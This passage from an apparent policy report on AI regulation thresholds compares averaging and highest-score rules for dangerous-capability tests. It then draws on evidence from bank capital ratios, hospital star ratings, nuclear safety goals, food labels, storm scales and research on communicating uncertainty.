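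They combined these scores with three kinds of average. For scores of 2 and 8, the arithmetic mean is 5. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 4. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and inverts the result, is 3.2. A model that is weak in one area therefore scores lower with the geometric and harmonic means than with the arithmetic mean.

The choice of mean hardly mattered for most of the models. GPT-4o, for example, scored 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84 on the three means. The threshold's level mattered far more.

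| Line | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 models | 8 models | 8 models |
| 4.0 | 4 models | 4 models | 4 models |
| 4.5 | 1 model | 1 model | 1 model |

Burden and colleagues describe 4.0 as a sensible threshold that models such as GPT-4o would pass, but in their table GPT-4o scores just below it. They favor the arithmetic mean because it is the simplest of the three means and gives almost the same results as the other two. The results are close because most of these models are about equally good in every area. The means would differ more for a model that is much stronger in some areas than in others.

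Burden and colleagues also tried counting the areas in which a model passes, and found that requiring one more pass could change the status of several models. The four tests in the EU study show the same effect. The table shows how many of the 33 models equal or beat GPT-4o on a given number of tests.

| Tests on which a model must match GPT-4o | Models covered |
|---|---|
| At least one | 16 |
| At least two | 11 |
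| At least three | 7 |
| All four | 5 |

The rules "at least one" and "all four" are both easy to explain, but "at least one" covers three times as many models, including some surprising ones. Llama 3 8B ranks 25th on the index but qualifies because it beat GPT-4o in mathematics by 0.1 points. Llama 2 7B qualifies because of a mathematics score that is almost certainly wrong.

### A model that is dangerous in only one area

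An average can miss a model that is dangerous in only one area, such as the earlier example of a model that is good only at hacking. Letting high scores make up for low ones is reasonable in university admissions, and Dawes notes that most judges would do this with grades and test scores. It makes less sense for dangerous abilities, because a model that can break into a power company's network is just as dangerous if it knows little biology.

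Suppose a regulator tests a model for four dangerous abilities, and a score of 80 in any one means the model could do serious harm. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Biology | Hacking | Self-replication | Manipulation | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong in everything | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Moderate in everything | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Hacking specialist | 20 | 90 | 20 | 20 | 37.5 | 90 |
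| Weak in everything | 30 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 35 |

A rule that covers models with an average score of at least 50 includes the first two models but not the specialist, which results in one false positive and one false negative. A rule that covers models with a highest score of at least 80 classifies all four correctly.

More sophisticated averages don't solve the problem. The specialist's geometric mean is 29 and its harmonic mean is 25, both further below the line of 50 than its simple average. A weighted average would catch the specialist only if hacking had at least 43% of the weight. Catching similar specialists in biology, self-replication and manipulation would require at least 43% for each of those areas too, which is impossible because the weights can't add up to more than 100%.

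The highest-score rule is also easier to explain than a weighted index, and it shows which ability triggered the law. But each added test gives a harmless model another chance to cross the threshold by luck. Suppose a model's true score is 70 in every area, the threshold is 80 and each test has a standard error of 5 points. The model has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold on one test, 9% on at least one of four and 21% on at least one of ten. Its average over four tests would almost never reach 80.

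A second test with fresh questions would remove most of these false positives. If the law applied only when a model crossed the same line twice, the chance of a false positive with four tests would fall from 9% to about 0.2%. But the chance of catching a specialist with a true score of 85 in one area would also fall, from 84% to 71%. A regulator more worried about missing such a model could instead use longer tests, which reduce both kinds of error.

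## What happened when bank, hospital and nuclear regulators faced this choice?

Without a list of dangerous models, nobody can test whether a simple AI index is more accurate than a complex one. Bank regulators' measures are easier to test, because dozens of large banks failed between 2007 and 2009 and researchers could check which measures had predicted the failures.

### Banks: the leverage ratio and risk weights

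A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, so regulators set a minimum. They can measure it in two ways:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

risk-based ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets.

To calculate the risk-based ratio, a bank multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects its risk. Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital, $60 billion of government bonds with a weight of 0% and $40 billion of company loans with a weight of 100%. Its leverage ratio is 4% and its risk-based ratio is 10%.

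The first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I (1988), had five weights and ran to 30 pages. A bank could work out its ratio with pen and paper. Basel II (2004) ran to 347 pages and let banks estimate risks with their own models, which usually lowered the capital they needed. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, put the number of calculations for a large bank at several million, up from fewer than ten a generation earlier. (Their title refers to a dog that catches a frisbee by keeping its angle of gaze constant, without solving any equations.)

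Haldane and Madouros compared the two ratios for about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the following crisis, 37 of them collapsed or needed government help. The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', while their risk-based ratios hadn't differed significantly. In a regression, each additional percentage point on the leverage ratio was associated with about 31% lower odds of failure.

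In *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), Aikman, Galesic and colleagues studied 116 large banks in 25 countries, 42 of which failed. For each measure, they found the cutoff that best separated failures from survivors. The table gives the percentage of failed banks that each cutoff flagged minus the percentage of survivors it flagged, so a perfect measure would score 100 points and a useless one 0.

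| Measure at the end of 2006 | Warning sign | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale funding (borrowing from institutions and markets) | Over $177 billion | About 40 |
| Leverage ratio | Under 4.15% | 39 |
| Loans divided by deposits | Over 1.42 | About 34 |
| Basel I risk-based ratio | Under 8.72% | About 22 |
| Net stable funding ratio (weights assets and funding by stability) | Under 1.02 | About 14 |

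The leverage ratio flagged 74% of the failed banks and 35% of the survivors. In a sample of this size, that means about 31 failures caught, 11 missed and 26 false alarms. The best cutoff for the risk-based ratio was above the median for surviving banks, so it would have flagged at least half of them.

These scores overstate how well every measure performs, because Aikman and colleagues chose the cutoffs using the same banks they tested the measures on. The comparison also covers only the simple Basel I weights, which banks were still reporting in 2006, so it can't show how Basel II's internal models would have performed.

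Combining measures would have helped a regulator who worried more about missed failures than false alarms. Aikman and colleagues built a decision tree with up to four yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the leverage ratio was below 4.1%. The tree caught 82% of failures but also flagged half of the survivors. It does better than the leverage ratio alone if a missed failure is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, by the arithmetic used earlier for AI thresholds. The tree flagged UBS, a Swiss bank, at the first question because the bank's leverage ratio was 1.7%. It cleared Wachovia, an American bank whose risky mortgages helped bring it down.

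#### When the simple measure does worse

Haldane and Madouros found the opposite for about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. The risk-based ratio, but not the leverage ratio, predicted failure. They offer two explanations. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets, or complex measures may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to estimate.

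Their regression with both ratios supports the view that asset risk matters. It follows from the definitions that

average risk weight = leverage ratio ÷ risk-based ratio.

Among banks with the same risk-based ratio, those with a higher leverage ratio therefore had riskier assets, and they failed more often.

The main weakness of a leverage ratio on its own is that it requires the same capital for safe and risky assets. If the minimum is 3%, a bank needs $3 billion of capital to hold either $100 billion of government bonds or $100 billion of loans to struggling companies. The loans pay more interest, so the rule gives the bank an incentive to take more risk.

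Simulations by Aikman and colleagues show a similar pattern. They modeled a typical British bank's company loans and set capital using only five years of data. With an internal model, losses exceeded capital in about 1% of years, ten times the intended rate. With the simple weights, losses almost never exceeded capital, partly because the weights required more of it. But the simple weights in Basel II's standard approach still did better than the model after the researchers rescaled them to require the same capital on average. For the riskiest loans alone, the simple weights did worse, with losses above capital in 19% to 30% of years, compared with 6% for the model.

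Aikman and colleagues removed most of the problem with a simple rule that each estimated chance of default be at least half the historical rate. Losses then exceeded capital only on the riskiest loans, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the standard weights.

#### Why Basel III kept both

Basel III, which regulators developed after the crisis, uses each measure to limit the other's errors. Before extra buffers, a bank needs high-quality capital equal to at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets and also at least 3% of its total exposures (roughly its total assets). For a bank with $100 billion of assets, the two rules work as follows.

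| Average risk weight | Capital under the 6% rule | Capital under the 3% rule | Rule that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $4.8 billion | $3 billion | Risk-based |
| 50% | $3 billion | $3 billion | Both |
| 30% | $1.8 billion | $3 billion | Leverage |

The risk-based rule makes risky banks hold more capital, and the leverage rule protects against weights that are too low.

Under the output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, a bank that uses internal models can't have risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure that the standard weights would give. If its model gives an average weight of 30% and the standard weights average 60%, the bank has to use 43.5%. The committee had evidence that the models were unreliable. In its 2013 comparison, large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans so differently that a bank with a 10% capital ratio could have reported anything from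 8% to 12%.

Haldane and Madouros thought a minimum leverage ratio of 3% was too low. They estimated that a minimum of about 4% would have given the fewest errors in the crisis, and that preventing the largest banks from failing would have taken more than 7%.

In 2026, countries are still introducing the output floor. The EU's floor is 55% this year and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, and the UK plans to start its version in January 2027. US regulators never adopted their first draft of the final Basel III rules, from 2023, but since 2010 US law has required a floor based on the standard weights. In April 2026, a new US rule relaxed the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks. Regulators argued that the requirement had discouraged banks from holding safe government bonds, which is the old objection to a leverage ratio.

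#### Fewer failures, simpler measures

AI regulators have little data, which favors simple measures. Haldane and Madouros fitted a model with five indicators to random samples of 100 American banks and used it to predict failures among about 4,300 others. It did worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. Even with samples of 1,000 banks, it did worse than a single measure of how easily a bank could raise cash. They had to discard any sample without a failure, because a model can't learn what predicts failure from banks that all survived. An AI regulator has only samples without a failure, since no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these laws describe.

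Training compute is still not equivalent to a leverage ratio, because capital absorbs losses directly, while compute is linked to harm only through a chain of imperfect correlations.

### Hospitals: from a statistical model to simple averages

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Medicare health insurance program, has given hospitals one to five stars since 2016. It originally sorted dozens of measures into seven groups. Deaths, safety, readmissions and patient experience each counted for 22% of the total, and the other three groups counted for 4% each.

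Within each group, a latent variable model set the weights. Like the statistical model behind Epoch AI's index, it assumes that a hidden quality explains the scores. YNHHSC/CORE's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019), a consultation paper that a Yale research center prepared for CMS, explains that each measure gets a "loading". A measure's loading is higher if it agrees with others in its group or covers more patients.

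Small differences in loadings can produce large differences in influence. In a textbook version of this model, a measure's weight is proportional to

loading ÷ (1 − loading²).

A loading of 0.90 gives a weight of 4.74, and a loading of 0.20 gives a weight of 0.21. The first loading is 4.5 times the second, but its weight is about 23 times as large.

In the safety group, one measure, usually PSI-90, dominated the other seven. PSI-90 combines ten kinds of harm to patients, most of them surgical. YNHHSC/CORE tested several ways to adjust for the number of patients behind each measure and got these loadings for February 2019.

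| Adjustment | PSI-90 | Bloodstream infections | Hip and knee complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients or similar count (in use) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Logarithm of that count | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Width of the confidence interval | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| None | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.06 |

Under the textbook formula, PSI-90 gets about 92% of the safety group's weight in the first row and about 5% in the second. A technical choice that few patients would hear of could therefore determine which hospitals looked safe.

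#### Rush's lost stars

Rush University Medical Center in Chicago had five stars from CMS but dropped to three in the July 2018 ratings that CMS previewed for hospitals. Chicago Booth's *Hospital ratings are deeply flawed* reports that most of the safety group's weight had moved from PSI-90 to complications after hip and knee surgery. Rush calculated that a single measure made up about 98% of the safety score, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Hospital says CMS star rating system has been wrong for two years*.

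Dan Adelman, a professor at Chicago Booth, pointed out that a hospital could improve on every measure relative to all other hospitals and still lose stars. Suppose a hospital scores 2 on one measure and −1 on another, with weights of 90% and 10%, for a total of 1.7. If both scores then rise by 0.2 but the weights switch, the total falls to −0.5.

Other hospitals were affected too. YNHHSC/CORE counted 152 of 3,630 hospitals whose ratings would have moved by two stars or more in July 2018, compared with 69 of 3,600 in the previous update. CMS withheld the new ratings. Some of the movement had ordinary causes, since PSI-90 used an entirely new period of data and CMS had replaced or removed other measures.

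CMS first tried to repair the model by changing how it counted infections. In YNHHSC/CORE's figures for July 2018, which appear to include this change, PSI-90 again had the highest loading, at 0.88, so one measure still dominated. Rush also objected to the repaired version. Advisory Board (2019) reports that Rush, in a second analysis covering the February 2019 ratings, found that the method penalized large hospitals and academic medical centers.

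Another proposal was to average each hospital's new score with its previous one. Weighting the two equally would have cut the number of large moves in July 2018 from 152 to 15. Patients, hospital leaders and technical experts opposed this because they wanted ratings based on current data.

The model worked much better for death rates. Those measures tended to agree with one another, and their loadings ranged from 0.3 to 0.75 and barely changed between updates. The safety measures had much less in common, so there was no clear underlying quality for the model to estimate.

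#### What the simple average lost

In December 2020, CMS (2020) announced that a simple average would replace the latent variable model in each group, starting with the 2021 ratings. According to the American Hospital Association's *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022), the aim was to make the ratings more transparent, equitable, stable and predictable. An expert panel convened in September 2020 by NQF, a body that reviews health care measures, had supported the simple average.

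The old model had some advantages over a simple average. It gave less weight to imprecise measures and could estimate a group score when some measures were missing. With a simple average, each measure makes up a third of the group score for a small hospital that reports only three. If measures have independent errors of the same size, the error in an average of three is about 1.6 times the error in an average of eight. The American Hospital Association found in 2022 that ratings were still volatile for hospitals that reported few measures.

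The old model also scored some small hospitals inaccurately, because it pulled the scores of hospitals with little data toward the average. Chicago Booth notes that this made some poorly performing hospitals look better than they were.

Simplifying the formula also moved some ratings as sharply as the old model had. Relias Media's *Latest CMS Star Ratings Include Welcome Changes* quotes a consultant with client hospitals that fell from five stars to three under the new method. Dropping the latent variable model had the largest effect of any change to the method. Nobody could prove which rating was right, because there is no independent measure of a hospital's overall quality. With the simpler formula, though, a hospital could see why its score had changed.

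The new method was still not fully predictable, because CMS kept an algorithm that sorts hospitals into five clusters by total score. A hospital's stars therefore still depend partly on how other hospitals score. High scores in one area could also hide low ones in another, so from 2026 a hospital in the bottom quarter for safety can't receive more than four stars.

An AI index could have the same problem as the hospital ratings if its operator keeps refitting it, as Epoch AI does with its index. A law could prevent this by fixing the weights until a scheduled review. Shifting weights should matter less for general ability, because scores on general AI tests tend to agree, as hospital death rates did. Scores on tests of hacking, biology and manipulation may agree less, as was the case with the hospital safety measures.

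The comparison has limits because many of the hospital measures count actual harm, such as deaths and infections, while AI tests mostly measure ability. CMS also gets new figures on these harms every year.

### Nuclear plants: from a tolerable risk to core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started with the harm it wanted to limit. Its 1986 policy statement on safety goals says that, for an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The risk of cancer death from a plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the risk of cancer death from all other causes.

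These goals are easy to understand but hard to check. An engineer would have to estimate how often the reactor's core could be damaged, how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it, how fast people would leave and how many would die. The NRC therefore uses two substitutes that need only the earlier estimates. Core damage frequency is how often the fuel is expected to overheat badly. Large early release frequency is how often a lot of radioactive material is expected to escape before people nearby can leave.

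The link between a goal and its substitute is a multiplication:

yearly risk of death = frequency of the event × chance of death if it happens.

NRC staff have worked through this with figures from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia.

| | Prompt deaths | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| People considered | Within 1 mile | Within 10 miles |
| Yearly risk from other causes | About 5 in 10,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |
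| Goal (0.1% of that risk) | 5 in 10 million | 20 in 10 million |
| Substitute measure | Large early release | Core damage |
| Limit on the substitute | 1 in 100,000 reactor-years | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years |
| Chance of death if it happens | 3% | 0.4% |
| Resulting yearly risk | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |

A plant that meets both limits should therefore meet both goals with some margin. The 1986 statement also suggested a limit of one large release per million reactor-years. The NRC gave up trying to define a "large release" in 1993, partly because that limit would have been much stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve.

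#### Estimating an accident that hasn't happened

Engineers estimate core damage frequency with a probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks possible accidents into steps. Suppose a plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time, and workers fail to restore power in time in 20% of cases. If the generators fail independently, the frequency of core damage from this sequence is

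0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 2.4 in a million per year.

But the generators might share a fault, such as bad fuel. If 5% of each generator's failures come from a shared cause, the chance that both fail rises from 0.04% to about 0.14%, and the frequency of core damage rises to about 8 in a million. A real assessment adds up many sequences, and assumptions like this one can change the total considerably.

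The first large American assessment, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a small loss of cooling water, which the study had correctly identified as an important source of risk despite its unreliable overall estimate.

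To account for uncertainty, engineers now give each input a range and calculate a range for the result. The NRC compares the mean result with its limit, which is 10 in 100,000 for core damage frequency. In the NRC's 1990 study of five plants, Surry's core damage frequency from equipment failures and other internal causes had a mean of about 4 in 100,000, which was under the limit. The median was lower, at about 2.3, because the mean is more sensitive to the worst cases. The 90% range ran from about 0.7 to 13, so Surry would have failed if it had been required to show with 95% confidence that it was under the limit.

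A range like this covers only the risks that the engineers included, so the NRC doesn't rely on the calculation alone. It also requires several independent layers of protection and safety margins in the design. The safety goals guide the NRC's own decisions, and exceeding one is not in itself a violation.

The numbers matter more when a plant wants to change its equipment or procedures. Under guidance dating from 1998, the NRC will normally consider a change that adds less than 1 in a million per year to core damage frequency. An addition between 1 and 10 in a million is acceptable only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000, and the NRC doesn't normally consider larger additions. Estimating the difference a change makes is more reliable than estimating a plant's total risk, because many of the errors are the same in the before and after estimates and cancel out.

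#### How long a record would be enough?

Even the nuclear industry has had too few accidents to test its estimates well. Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones have had severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, well above the American limit of one per 10,000. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 12,000 to one per 1,700, so it just includes the limit. The true uncertainty is greater, because a single tsunami caused all three failures at Fukushima and the reactors had very different designs.

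A record without accidents would also have to be very long. Showing with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is no higher than p takes about 3 ÷ p years without an accident. For a core damage risk of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 reactor-years. The earlier example red line for AI allowed each model a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a biological attack. Confirming from experience that models meet that limit would take about 3,000 model-years without an attack, but developers replace their leading models every few months.

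AI regulators could still start from a tolerable risk and derive a measurable limit from it, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend, but the calculation would be much less reliable. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened because they have long records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Nobody has comparable records for the steps between a model's answer and a biological attack, and several of those steps depend on people who would change their plans if one route were blocked.

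## What do people understand from a threshold, a grade or a score?

CMS simplified its hospital ratings partly to make them more transparent. Researchers have tested whether simpler numbers help readers of food labels, storm warnings and official statistics. Some of their experiments measure comprehension, such as whether a shopper can tell which of three pizzas is healthiest. Others measure decisions, such as which pizza the shopper buys. A label can greatly improve comprehension while changing decisions very little.

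### One letter or a list of nutrients

Nutri-Score, a food label that France adopted in 2017, grades products from a green A to a red E. Its formula adds points for calories, sugar, saturated fat and salt, and subtracts points for fiber, protein, fruit and vegetables. An older label, Reference Intakes, lists each nutrient in grams and as a percentage of a daily reference amount.

In *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (2018), Egnell, Talati and colleagues asked 12,015 people in 12 countries to rank three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality. Participants ranked the foods first without a label and then with one of five labels, chosen at random. The table compares each label with Reference Intakes. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of a larger improvement in ranking were three times as high as with Reference Intakes.

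| Label | What it shows | Odds ratio, everyone | Odds ratio, people who remembered the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One colored letter | 3.07 | 3.64 |
| Multiple Traffic Lights | A color for each nutrient | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| Health Star Rating | One star rating | 1.37 | 1.76 |
| Warning symbol | A warning for each excessive nutrient | 1.28 | 2.00 |
| Reference Intakes | Numbers for each nutrient | 1 | 1 |

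Nutri-Score came first in every country. It raised the number of correct cake rankings by 229%, compared with 17% for Reference Intakes. Only 62% of participants remembered seeing their label, and only 48% of those shown the warning symbol did. The warning symbol did much better among people who remembered it, so its main weakness may be that people overlook it. That comparison is less reliable than the main one, because people who notice labels may differ from people who don't.

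The ranking task suited Nutri-Score because participants had to judge overall quality, which is what the letter grades. If the researchers had asked which pizza contained the least salt, the labels that list nutrients would have had the advantage. Critics object that a single letter leaves out this kind of detail. A food with 8 unfavorable points and 5 favorable ones has a net score of 3, and so does a food with 3 unfavorable points and no favorable ones. Both get the same letter, although a person with high blood pressure might need to avoid one of them.

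The dispute is also about who does the research. Serge Hercberg, one of Egnell's coauthors, led the team that developed Nutri-Score. Italy promotes a rival label, the NutrInform Battery, which shows each nutrient separately. *A 20-Country Comparative Assessment of the Effectiveness of Nutri-Score vs. NutrInform Battery* (He, Mazzù and Baccelloni, 2023), by three researchers at universities in Rome, compared how well people felt they understood each label and how much they liked it. *Comparative Effectiveness in terms of Understanding of Nutri-Score and NutrInform in Spain* (Fialon, Babio and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which Hercberg's group tested whether 1,026 Spanish adults read the labels correctly. People can feel sure they understand a label and still misread it, so each label could win on a different measure. A designer's involvement doesn't make a result wrong, but a regulator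 should want confirmation from researchers who helped design neither label.

The evidence on purchases is weaker than the evidence on comprehension. *Consumers’ food choices, understanding and perceptions* reports a Belgian experiment in which Nutri-Score again best helped people rank foods, but their choices didn't differ significantly between labels. It also describes a more favorable French trial, in which about 12,000 people shopped in a simulated online supermarket. Those who saw Nutri-Score chose the healthiest food overall.

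Shoppers don't spend real money in a simulated purchase, but *An Evaluation of the Nutri-Score System along the Reasoning for Scientific Substantiation*, a review of the evidence, found only three randomized trials of actual purchases. In one of them, researchers gave Nutri-Score information to some of the 484 participants in a university cafeteria. These customers were 10% more likely to buy a healthier item, but they also spent more, bought more calories and bought no less unhealthy food. Some may have added a healthier item to their usual purchase instead of replacing it, such as a yogurt alongside a pastry.

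A catering trial had a better result. *Impact of the Front-of-Pack Label Nutri-Score* compared about 36,000 meals at two sites, only one of which introduced the label. Meals at that site became healthier at first, and later people ate smaller amounts. With only two sites, though, some other difference between them could explain part of the change.

### Storm categories and air quality colors

The Saffir–Simpson scale, which US forecasters use for hurricanes, has five categories based only on wind speed. But wind causes 8% of deaths from US hurricanes, compared with 49% for storm surge (seawater that the storm pushes ashore) and 27% for rain, according to *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025). Hurricane Katrina was a Category 3 storm when it killed more than 1,800 people in 2005, mostly because of flooding.

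A proposed replacement, the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, grades wind, surge and rain separately from 1 to 5. The overall category is the highest of the three grades, or one higher if two hazards share a grade of 3 or more. The most extreme combinations reach a new Category 6. A storm graded 3 for wind, 1 for surge and 5 for rain is a Category 5. On the current scale it is a Category 3, and the average of the three grades is also 3.

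Mol and colleagues tested both scales on 4,000 people in US coastal states, who read warnings about ten invented storms. Everyone saw the same forecasts of wind speed, surge height and rainfall, and only the categories differed. People with the new scale correctly identified the main hazard for an average of 3.7 of the ten storms, compared with 1.3 for people with the old one. Both scores are low, partly because some storms had two equally severe hazards and the researchers accepted only one answer.

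The effect on decisions was smaller and more mixed. Participants rated how likely they were to evacuate on a scale from 1 to 5. For the four storms that the new scale placed at least two categories higher, the average rose from 4.1 to 4.3. For the two storms that had the same category on both scales, it fell from 3.1 to 2.7, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that a surge of 8 feet sounds less frightening once a forecaster calls it "Category 2". Fewer people might evacuate needlessly when the number is lower, but some who should leave might also stay home. The experiment measured only intentions, at a time when no storm was threatening the US mainland.

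An AI regulator could face the same problem. A statement that a model can find serious flaws in common software might worry people more than the label "level 2 of 5", even if both describe the same model.

The US Air Quality Index also uses the worst component. The Environmental Protection Agency converts the concentration of each pollutant, C, into a number between 0 and 500:

index = I₁ + (I₂ − I₁) × (C − C₁) ÷ (C₂ − C₁).

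C₁ and C₂ are the ends of the concentration band that contains C, and I₁ and I₂ are the index values at those ends. For fine particles, the band from 35.5 to 55.4 micrograms per cubic meter corresponds to index values from 101 to 150. A reading of 45 therefore gives an index of about 124, which is orange, or "unhealthy for sensitive groups". If ozone has an index of 60 that day, the city still reports 124. Averaging the two would give 92, which is yellow, and people with asthma might not realize they should be careful.

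The index doesn't go up when several pollutants are bad at once. A city that scores 140 for both ozone and particles reports 140, the same as a city that scores 140 for only one of them. The new hurricane scale partly avoids this by adding a category for two equally severe hazards.

People can't tell from a color alone what to do, so the agency attaches advice to each one. A small experiment suggests that such advice helps. Space City Weather's *We're updating our flood scale. Here's why* describes a test with 100 adults from five Gulf Coast states, half of whom saw a flood scale with suggested actions at each level, such as fueling vehicles at Stage 3. The site reports that the new version worked and has adopted it. The equivalent for an AI threshold would be to state the consequence next to the trigger, so that readers learn both that a model has crossed the threshold and what its developer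 must now do.

### Do error margins reduce trust?

Test scores need error margins, but officials may fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. Some participants read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

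The table gives the combined results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Compared with the figure alone | Numerical range | Sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

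A range therefore reduced trust in the source almost not at all, while a vague sentence reduced it more. The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers each saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an estimate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

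*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The 10,519 participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and didn't significantly change trust in its source.

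These results are good news for a regulator that wants to publish error margins, but people may keep their trust partly because they pay little attention to the range. In one of the earlier experiments, halving or doubling the range's width had no significant effect on how uncertain the figure seemed. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in the UK, some participants read that about 555 people a day were dying of COVID-19, and others also saw a range of 439 to 698. Both groups considered the figure equally certain. Readers might likewise overlook the difference between METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and a much narrower one, such as 11 to 13 hours. A regulator could help by stating what the interval means for the rule, for example that the model might be above or below an eight-hour threshold.

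*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, however, reports parallel trials in Norway and the US of a health message advising people to wear glasses as protection against COVID-19. A margin of error made one Norwegian version of the message seem less trustworthy, though the effect in the US wasn't significant. It also made people less willing to follow the advice. That may be a sensible response to weak evidence, but it is a drawback if the aim is to persuade.

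Admitting uncertainty may protect trust if a claim later has to be corrected. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which people learned that a vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said. Their trust fell less if the first message had mentioned uncertainty. AI regulators will probably have to correct some scores too, because many tests have turned out to contain broken or leaked questions.

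People who want to persuade have a reason to avoid numbers. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, ran experiments in which members of the public described probabilities to one another and academics described research findings to policymakers. An incentive to persuade made senders 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers. They also slanted their words more than their numbers, and the recipients were persuaded. A developer that reports "no meaningful uplift" could slant its wording in the same way, so a regulator should ask for the estimate behind the phrase.

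### How officials weigh evidence

Officials may read numbers differently from the public. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local government employees pairs of invented programs and asked which they would recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of each program, including its results and the quality of the evidence.

| Change in the description | Increase in the chance of a recommendation |
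|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 percentage points |
| Favorable instead of unfavorable politics | 8.9 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| Randomized experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 points (not significant) |

The size of a program's effect influenced participants far more than the reasons to believe it. They even rated evidence as more reliable when the effect was larger and nothing else about the evidence had changed. Describing a large effect as a percentage change, rather than a change in percentage points, raised support by over 10 points. Similarly, if a model improves from 10% to 15% on a dangerous task, its developer could call this a rise of 5 percentage points, and a critic could call it a 50% increase.

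Only 0.7% of the people invited took part, and only 2.5% of the participants were elected officials, so legislators might respond differently. But if they respond similarly, publishing a sample size or a confidence interval won't be enough to stop them from acting on a score that is too imprecise. A rule that builds the interval into the threshold, as in the earlier burden-of-proof examples, doesn't depend on each official noticing the interval.

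### What is known about AI metrics

No published experiment seems to have tested how legislators or the public interpret FLOP counts, time horizons or composite indices. The closest evidence comes from *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026), which describes interviews with 18 people who work for the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Most found raw test scores impossible to interpret. Even technical staff didn't know common tests such as MMLU and couldn't judge whether a given score was good.

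The interviewees also said that raw scores would tempt them to pick the highest-scoring model, even if another model worked just as well in practice and was better in other respects. The city therefore built an overview that rates models from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy. The interviews show why staff wanted these ratings, but they can't show whether the ratings help staff choose better models.

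*More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of practitioners, found that companies building products with AI often cope by writing their own tests. Legislators don't have that option, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes policymakers as having to work out what AI can do from a patchwork of tests and sources.

Specialists also have trouble. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts to turn test results into a probability of harm. They told the experts the hardest hacking task that a hypothetical model could solve. The tasks ranged from one that took the fastest human team 7 minutes to one that took 5.5 hours. The experts then estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware, given a 25% chance without AI.

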